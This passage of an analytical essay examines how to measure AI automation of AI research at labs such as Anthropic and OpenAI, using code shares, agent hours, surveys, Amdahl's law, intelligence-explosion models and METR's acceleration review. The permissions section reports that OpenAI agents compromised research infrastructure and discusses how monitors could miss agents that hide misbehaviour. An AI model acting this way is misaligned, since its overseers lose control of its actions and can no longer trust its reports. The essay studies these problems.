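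How much faster the work gets is therefore a separate question. A post on Redwood Research's blog guesses that engineers whose AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from Anthropic's eightfold increase that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Every standard economic model Kwa tried implies this, but Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

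The dispute is about how useful the extra code is. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, which supports part of Kwa's assumption. But well-written code can still be unnecessary. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

AI generated half of Google's new code, according to parent company Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, which Chan and colleagues cite. That figure is older than Anthropic's 80% and covers all of Google rather than just Google DeepMind. The companies may also attribute code differently, for example when a person edits an AI's draft, so the gap between the two figures need not mean an equal gap in automation.

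### Human time and agent time

Chan and colleagues propose measuring how researchers spend their days with software that uses AI to classify the activity on their screens. A shift from writing code and analysing results towards prompting agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss ideas that people have away from their desks. It would also count all hours equally, although an hour of review can take far more concentration than an hour of typing. Staff might object to the surveillance.

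OpenAI has instead published figures on how long its agents work. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the total human working time. Running time is hard to convert into work done. An agent that spends all night on a bug it can't fix adds to the total, and so do five agents trying the same fix in parallel, while an agent that finishes a day's work in an hour adds only an hour.

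OpenAI also classified the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the pieces of words that models produce. This probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the project's code.

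Some of OpenAI's best evidence of automation comes from how often its researchers sought help from colleagues. Several teams held sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance declined in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions moved. Nobody set out to measure automation with these figures, so staff had little reason to influence them.

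Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight human hours still involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no correction. The companies define difficulty and success differently, so the figures cannot be compared directly.

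The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August. Automation should increase this number, but so should more computing power, and OpenAI's supply of it had grown considerably since 2025.

### What staff report

Surveys come closest to measuring automation as it happens, because a researcher may notice within days that a new model can do part of the job, long before payroll changes. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how many hours a week AI saves on each kind of task, how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and how the job has changed in recent months. For important decisions, such as launching a training run, they suggest adding questions about AI's role to the existing approval process. One possible question is whether staff adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes.

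Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly, though with different questions and groups:

- August 2025: 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.
- February 2026: Anthropic asked 16 staff about the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that the model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers.
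- March 2026: 130 members of research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much.
- Also on Mythos Preview: one of 18 researchers thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist, as Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports.

The last two results are compatible, because a tool can make people several times as productive and still be unable to do anyone's job alone. Reported gains rose from 1.5 times in August 2025 to four times in March 2026, but these figures may not be comparable, because the later poll covered only research teams and explicitly asked them to imagine having no AI.

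The February survey had the greatest consequences. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its risk judgement mainly on those 16 answers because Claude had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and said that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

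The fourfold estimate has also been questioned. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for credible internal measurements of uplift, which would be hard but feasible. Anthropic finds the estimate plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Self-reports mislead partly because someone who has used agents every day for a year has to guess how long the same work would take without them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. People also come to expect more as they get used to the tools, so they may rate the same benefit lower a year later. And once AI has fully taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

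Even an accurate report of speed can exaggerate the benefit. METR (2026) designed a survey that separates speed (the difference in how long tasks take) from value (what employees, their team or their leadership would find valuable). In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have been done, so although the benefit was real, it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

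Speed can also understate the benefit, when AI makes a more valuable project possible. METR thinks the value question is closer to what matters, but it is more subjective, because people have to judge the worth of their own work as well as how long it takes.

### Why headcount can rise

A fall in headcount may come last, because AI makes researchers more valuable until it can replace them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and every project takes 100 hours of human work. They complete 20,000 projects a year. AI then does 90% of the work on each project, leaving 10 hours for people to choose goals and check results, so the same staff could complete 200,000. If the company has enough computing power and good ideas for 250,000, it needs 1,250 researchers. Its headcount rises by a quarter even though AI does most of the work. Once AI can also do the last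 10 hours, the company no longer needs researchers for these projects.

The result depends on how many more projects are worth running. With computing power for only 100,000 projects, the company would need just 500 researchers, and headcount would fall well before full automation. A growing research staff is therefore weak evidence that little has been automated, particularly at a company whose computing power is growing quickly.

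Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how widely researchers' performance varies, since people who use AI well may come to outperform those who don't. That gap could appear while total headcount is still rising. But companies would have to measure performance through salaries, computing budgets or the number of code changes, and none of these reliably shows who had the important idea.

### Money and computing power

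The capital share should rise as AI replaces staff. Chan and colleagues define it as

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, with no other costs, has a capital share of 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to pay for a larger training run, the share rises to 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, with no new automation. The share also rises to 86% (6 ÷ 7) if the company instead keeps its computing budget the same and halves its staff costs by replacing staff with AI that runs on existing machines.

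Automation can also leave the share unchanged. If researchers become more valuable and the company's wage bill and computing budget both double, the share is still 75% (12 ÷ 16).

To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know how much of the computing power goes to internal inference, which serves the company's own staff. If internal inference grows much faster than customers' use, the company is probably automating, whereas growth in both may only mean that the business is expanding.

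According to OpenAI, its median researcher in mid-August used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 230 working days, that comes to about $140,000 and $1.6 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but inference for the heaviest users still costs about as much as a very high salary.

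The allocation of computing power can also change for reasons that have little to do with automation. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power they lost, but an analyst who saw only the Astra figures would have thought that research had slowed sharply.

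Anthropic's September figures include how it divided computing power between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. A single week can be unrepresentative if a large training run begins or ends in it. Anthropic also warns, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most capable models, so a small share does not show that the company does little safety work. A change in the share over time would be more informative. Computing power is easier to verify than survey answers or AI-rated tasks, and Wheatley reports that Anthropic describes it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

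### Permissions, defects and incidents

The remaining measures concern oversight as much as automation. A permission list covers actions such as changing a live product's code or starting a training run, but it may not match practice. Managers may grant exceptions for months before anyone updates the list, and people may click to give a required approval without reviewing the action.

Permissions can also become stricter while automation increases. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with significant extra restrictions. Less than a month later, its agents were working three times as many hours as its researchers. A permission list would have shown tighter control over agents while the company relied on them more than ever.

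Anthropic's monitoring figures show that people can check very little of the agents' work themselves. One system examines actions before agents carry them out. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers, and automated systems handle the rest.

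A low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if the monitor catches most harmful actions, because agents that hide their misbehaviour would also produce few blocks. The count also mixes accidents with deliberate subversion. Chan and colleagues want companies to record the two separately, along with the severity of each incident and how they detected it. If a company doubles the number of agents it runs, incidents will tend to double even if the agents behave no worse, so the rate matters as well as the total.

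Defect counts depend just as heavily on how hard a company looks for defects. Anthropic now has Claude review code changes before they enter its codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A company that introduces such a reviewer will record more defects before release and fewer afterwards, even if the quality of new code stays the same. Chan and colleagues therefore propose recording when the company found each defect and what kind of review the work had already passed.

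## Why can progress speed up sharply while the measures barely move?

A company's records of automation can be accurate yet give little warning that its research is about to speed up sharply. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over most research tasks without speeding up progress much, because the work still has to wait for one activity that needs people, such as setting the direction of research. If AI then took over that activity too, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics changed only slightly. They don't quantify this effect, but a formula from computer science shows how large it could be.

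### The last few per cent

Amdahl's law gives the speed of a whole process when only part of it becomes faster. Let f be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s the number of times faster AI does that work. Then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI works 50 times as fast as a person. If AI takes over 90 hours of the work, it finishes that part in 1.8 hours. The researcher still needs 10 hours for the rest, so the project takes 11.8 hours and goes 8.5 times as fast. The speedup rises to 14.5 times with 95% of the work automated, 34 times with 99%, and 50 times with 100%.

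If the automated share rose from 90% to 100%, a measure of it would rise by only 10 percentage points, but research would become almost six times as fast. Smaller rises also have much more effect near the top of the scale. An increase of 5 percentage points makes the project about 11% faster when it starts from 50%, but about three and a half times as fast when it starts from 95%.

Making AI faster helps less than enabling it to do more of the work. With 90% of the work automated, raising AI's speed from 50 to 500 times a person's would increase the overall speedup only from 8.5 to 9.8 times, and it could never exceed 10 however fast the AI became. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of research whose tasks are complements, so more of one task does little to make up for a lack of another. In the model, better technology gives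 a company more AI research from the same computing power (efficiency) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do (capability). In Amdahl's terms, efficiency raises s and capability raises f.

If AI's own working time is negligible, research speed doubles each time the share of work done by humans halves. As that share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the automated share rises only from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. A company would therefore see the acceleration more clearly by tracking how quickly the human share halves than by tracking the automated share, although both measures use the same data.

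No existing index measures f directly. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026 accounted for 26% of working time, and AI contributed nothing else. Research would then have been only 1.3 times as fast as without AI. But AI also collaborated on about 65% of the work. If it made that part three times as fast and left the remaining 9% unchanged, research would have been 3.2 times as fast overall, and most of the time saved would have come from work that AI did not lead.

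Amdahl's law also leaves out how people respond. In the example, one researcher does everything and can spend the hours that AI frees on the next project. A company might instead have 90 engineers and 10 scientists, with every project needing nine hours of engineering for each hour of science. If AI takes over all the engineering, the company can run ten times as many projects if all 90 engineers are good scientists, but no more than before if none of them can do science.

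Researchers may also change the work itself. They could run many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, so a shortage of good judgement would matter less than the formula implies. Or progress may keep requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model, in which research may go very fast but people remain central to it.

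### Waiting for experiments

Researchers also have to wait for computing power. Suppose the 100-hour project consisted of 80 hours of human work and 20 hours of waiting for experiments to finish, and AI speeds up only the human work.

| Human work automated | Speed with no waiting | Speed when a fifth of the original time was waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 3.9 |
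| 99% | 34 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 4.6 |

If we include the time spent waiting for experiments, automating the last tenth of the human work makes research 1.4 times as fast instead of six times. If experiments are the main limit on the speed of research, a last human bottleneck is much less dangerous than Chan and colleagues fear.

AI might shorten the waiting time, however, by choosing experiments better, extracting more from small ones, or writing code that runs them faster. Analysts disagree mainly about how far better research can make up for scarce computing power. This affects both their estimates of how much progress a given uplift produces and their views on whether an acceleration would continue.

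### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 and infers how much uplift researchers must be getting.

1. Capability depends on the computing power that goes into training and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Let w be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, overall progress doubles only when algorithmic progress becomes 1 + 1/w times as fast. That is 2.5 times if w is two-thirds, and 3 times if w is a half. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
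2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. Labour uplift then has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at perhaps 10 times.

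Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. A tenfold uplift in this sense is as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. This helps more than having ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination.

Two estimates from April 2026 had put the requirement in very different places. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Its staff survey had put the observed uplift at about 4, which implies 40. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the requirement at about 5, using a formula much like Cotra's:

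overall progress = 2/3 × (labour uplift)^0.55 + 1/3

The table shows what different exponents on labour imply. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible too.

| Estimate | Algorithms' share of progress | Exponent on labour | Uplift that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, central | 2/3 | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Greenblatt, labour matters more | 2/3 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Greenblatt, labour matters less | 2/3 | 0.3 | 21 |
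| Cotra, before diminishing returns | about 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.5 | 4 to 9 |
| Anthropic | unpublished | unpublished | about 40, if it observed 4 |

In Greenblatt's formula, a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast, while Anthropic's figure is twice as fast. The estimates differ mostly because of the exponent on labour, which reflects how much progress depends on people rather than experiments. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, Anthropic's figure would require an exponent of about 0.25.

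Anthropic may also have meant something else by uplift. Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings, including these:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it (the meaning in both formulas)
- how many more staff the company would need instead
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI

The last of these tends to give the highest number, because last week's work includes tasks nobody would have attempted by hand. In April Greenblatt guessed that the uplift in the first sense was only about 1.55, which by the same formula speeds up overall progress by less than a fifth. If the survey's 4 reflected a true uplift of about 1.55, then ten times the true uplift is about 15, much closer to the other estimates.

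Later evidence counts against Anthropic's estimate. Between the spring and November, reported uplift tripled from about 4 to about 12, rather than rising tenfold, while METR judged that progress had roughly doubled. The comparison is loose because the later uplift figure is informal and METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3. But it suggests that anyone relying on the April estimate would have expected far more warning from staff surveys than they got.

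Kwa instead estimates uplift from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and everything else contribute equally to research output. Then eight times the code, with no other improvement, gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

The answer hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If it substitutes well, they would shift most of their hours into coding, so a smaller increase in coding speed would explain the same amount of code.

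The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding and to the value of the code. If coding took 30% of researchers' time, the uplift is 1.9. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person for the same function, the real increase in code is fourfold and the uplift is 2. Kwa's estimate is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, the unadjusted uplift of 2.8 makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, so the code data suggest that progress speeds up substantially by mid-2026 but does not double in speed.

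We can combine this conversion with the bottleneck arithmetic, assuming equal exponents and that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress. The 8.5-fold speed at 90% automation then makes overall progress 2.3 times as fast, and the 50-fold speed at 100% makes it 5 times as fast. Computing power limits the jump, but progress still more than doubles while the automated share rises by 10 points. Greenblatt trusts such formulas only for increases below about thirtyfold, so the second figure is less reliable.

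### Does acceleration feed itself?

A company whose research doubles in speed might stay at the new pace, slow down again, or keep getting faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what would happen once AI could do all of AI research, with the number of chips fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The outcome depends on the returns to software research, which in essence is

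r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, the feedback more than offsets the growing difficulty, and progress keeps accelerating. Suppose that doubling the effort always doubles the immediate rate of progress, and that software efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time. If r is 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months.

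Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1. If so, the first fully automated systems might produce dramatically better ones within months. But they measured research effort only by headcount, while computing power for experiments was also growing. If the added computing power caused some of the progress, r for labour alone is lower.

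Other researchers expect limited computing power to hold progress back. According to Chan and colleagues, Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress. METR's finding at Anthropic counts against the strongest version of that claim, but it provides little evidence about how full automation would affect progress if the supply of chips were fixed.

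Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, and below 1 it can't. Three other quantities matter: φ, which shows how existing progress affects the search for new ideas; λ, which is below 1 when parallel researchers duplicate each other's work; and γ, the weight of computing power in research. Once AI can replace human researchers, runaway growth in software requires:

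- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1, if σ is below 1

Whitfill and Wu think the top condition is possible. They find the bottom one fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI. The formulas that Cotra and Greenblatt use correspond to the middle condition.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw computing power, they got a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes. But AI models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead, they got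 a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are not enough to tell which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was one-third of training computing at every company and in every year. If the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

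Computing power may limit progress in another way, because some better algorithms pay off mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the computing power. If most algorithmic advances are like this, AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from their discoveries than past trends suggest.

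### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put current numbers into a similar model. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms exceeds 1: the return to research, the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from better AI. They set the return to research at 1 and the gain in capability at 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI). The gain in research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

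Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose to fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. They think a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

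Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but one estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold. If effort still triples, the return to research is then about 2.1, the threshold falls to 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than the model assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

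The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so it could stay below the threshold even after the latest gains had passed it. If uplift at Anthropic really rose from 4 to 12 between the spring and November, the gain per ECI point was above 15% unless the company's models improved by more than about seven points in that time. That calculation overstates the strength of the feedback loop, because uplift on people's tasks is larger than the gain in total research effort, which includes computing power.

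In the sceptical *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September, Naam (2026) puts the loop much further from the threshold, estimating that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a shortfall of that size corresponds to a true uplift of only about 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025, close to Greenblatt's guess in April. Much of the disagreement between Naam and those who expect an explosion may therefore be about how much faster researchers really work with AI.

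Naam also argues that AI progress already takes exponentially growing resources, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. Cotra makes a similar point about diminishing returns, but warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam expects very rapid progress without a sudden explosion, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Naam also saw no signs of acceleration in the data, but METR's report on Anthropic undercut that claim less than six weeks later. The report does not refute Naam's main argument, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress.

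An acceleration could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose running cost is the sum of the costs of two necessary processes, only one of which AI knows how to improve. As the cost of that process falls, the other makes up nearly all of the total, and further work on the first achieves little. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the product of research instead of the research itself. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs. Some of the easier improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

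The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be explosive in the strict sense, heading for infinity at a fixed date, only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always took at least a month, there could be no more than 12 generations a year. Eth and Davidson reply to this kind of objection that more efficient algorithms have historically shortened training runs and experiments, and could continue to do so. Even if growth were not explosive in this sense, it could still be faster than exponential, which would be fast enough to trouble a regulator.

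### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Experiments could test some of these disagreements, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for them in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The results would help show whether σ is closer to 2.58 or zero, at least for today's research.

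Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop were less hopeful about evidence in general. Those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away data that seemed to favour the other side. In 2025, leading models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear.

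Evidence of rapid automation is just as ambiguous. One side thinks that as the share of automated tasks rises, AI will help to automate the rest even sooner. The other side thinks companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so a rapid rise only means that they will sooner reach the tasks that AI can't do.

Since the workshop, data have shown that AI can speed up progress at a leading company well before it automates everything. They have not shown how long full automation would then take. If AI takes over 90% of the work, it may take over the last 10% within months or only after many years. Until AI starts taking over that last 10%, the automated share, the code counts and the staff surveys would look the same in both cases.

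## How late did the signs of acceleration at Anthropic become visible?

Anthropic offers the best-documented test so far of how long people take to notice that AI progress has sped up. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had tested its models throughout those 13 months and published staff surveys, risk reports and index scores. Several of these pointed towards an acceleration, but careful readers had reasons to doubt each one. One difficulty is that a change in the rate of progress is much harder to measure than progress itself.

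### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

Models soon outgrow any single benchmark. A capability index gets around this by placing many benchmarks of different difficulty on one long scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's method, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that test designers also use to compare students who sat different exams. In a common version, each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

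score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A computer searches for the values of a, c and d that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models don't all have to be scored on the same tests, as long as their sets of tests overlap enough.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73%, and one at 180 scores 95%. A difference of two percentage points corresponds to less than one index point near the middle of the range, but to more than three between 93% and 95%. A few faulty questions on a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore distort a model's index score considerably.

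AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and also includes Epoch AI's public data. The internal and public data overlap little, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores of its leading models against time and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen break point and one after it. The estimate of acceleration is the slope ratio:

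slope ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed, provided that steady progress produces a straight line on the index. The ratio also depends on where the analyst puts the break, especially when only one or two models come after it.

### Mythos Preview and the choice of break point

The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, depends heavily on the choice of break. It is 1.86 with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 4.28 with a break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

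The two ratios correspond to about the same amount of progress. Mythos Preview came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 and two months after Opus 4.6, and multiplying each period by its ratio gives a little over eight months of progress at the old rate in both cases. The ratios differ because one fit spreads that progress over more than four months and the other over two. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one model and one two-month gap, so it's weak evidence of a lasting fourfold acceleration.

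A trend line fitted to eight Anthropic models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only about 1 point above the line, which is within the normal scatter. One reader took this to mean that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve its Opus models. However, Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not affect the slope of the frontier.

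There were other reasons to think the jump might not last. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, notes that the model seemed to belong to a new tier larger than Opus. If the extra size produced much of the gain, later models might return to a slower pace. According to the post, the model's training compute was probably close to the industry's long-run trend, but could still have been above Anthropic's own.

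Anthropic might also have optimised its models for its internal benchmarks, which would raise their AECI scores above what Epoch AI would measure independently. The post discusses this possibility alongside Naam's re-scoring of Mythos Preview. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* later weakened this objection by pointing out that Epoch AI's public index, which uses no internal benchmarks or unreleased models, also shows Anthropic speeding up in late 2025.

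Soon after the release, Todd judged that an acceleration was possible but that it was too early to tell. Later figures suggest this was fair. METR's November chart shows AECI rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, against roughly 15 before. A model on the faster trend would have been about 7 points above the old trend by April, close to where Mythos Preview was. But Opus 4.6 should also have been about 4 points above the old trend in February, and Anthropic could still treat it as part of that trend. In April, Mythos Preview's score could reasonably be explained either by a rate of progress that had doubled since October or by a one-off jump.

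### Anthropic's reports and METR's May review

The change was also slow to appear in Anthropic's risk reports, which set out how dangerous it considers its models. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. It based this mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticized the survey's small size and unclear questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It ultimately agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It also urged Anthropic to publish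 more leading indicators.

METR's objection that research could speed up well before full automation turned out to be the most important. The survey question was whether the model could do a researcher's job, and the answer could be "no" even if research was already going much faster.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it covered events only up to 15 July, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could request an external review of the report but had not done so. The report disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as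 low, but with noticeably less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Anthropic's public report was fairly definite about how much AI had sped up its research, but a private version that METR also read was less so. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2 times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from a leading indicator in that version.

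The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's early-warning threshold is roughly a doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was still some way off, while Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed it.

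Anthropic published later estimates in the system cards that accompany its new models. In late September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, and the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 included more recent internal models. All these estimates came out within about six weeks, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 reflects differences in the data behind them more than any change in Anthropic's pace over that time.

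### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

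Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the assessment, gives the main figures. They all compare progress since October 2025 with an earlier period.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same question under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
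| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

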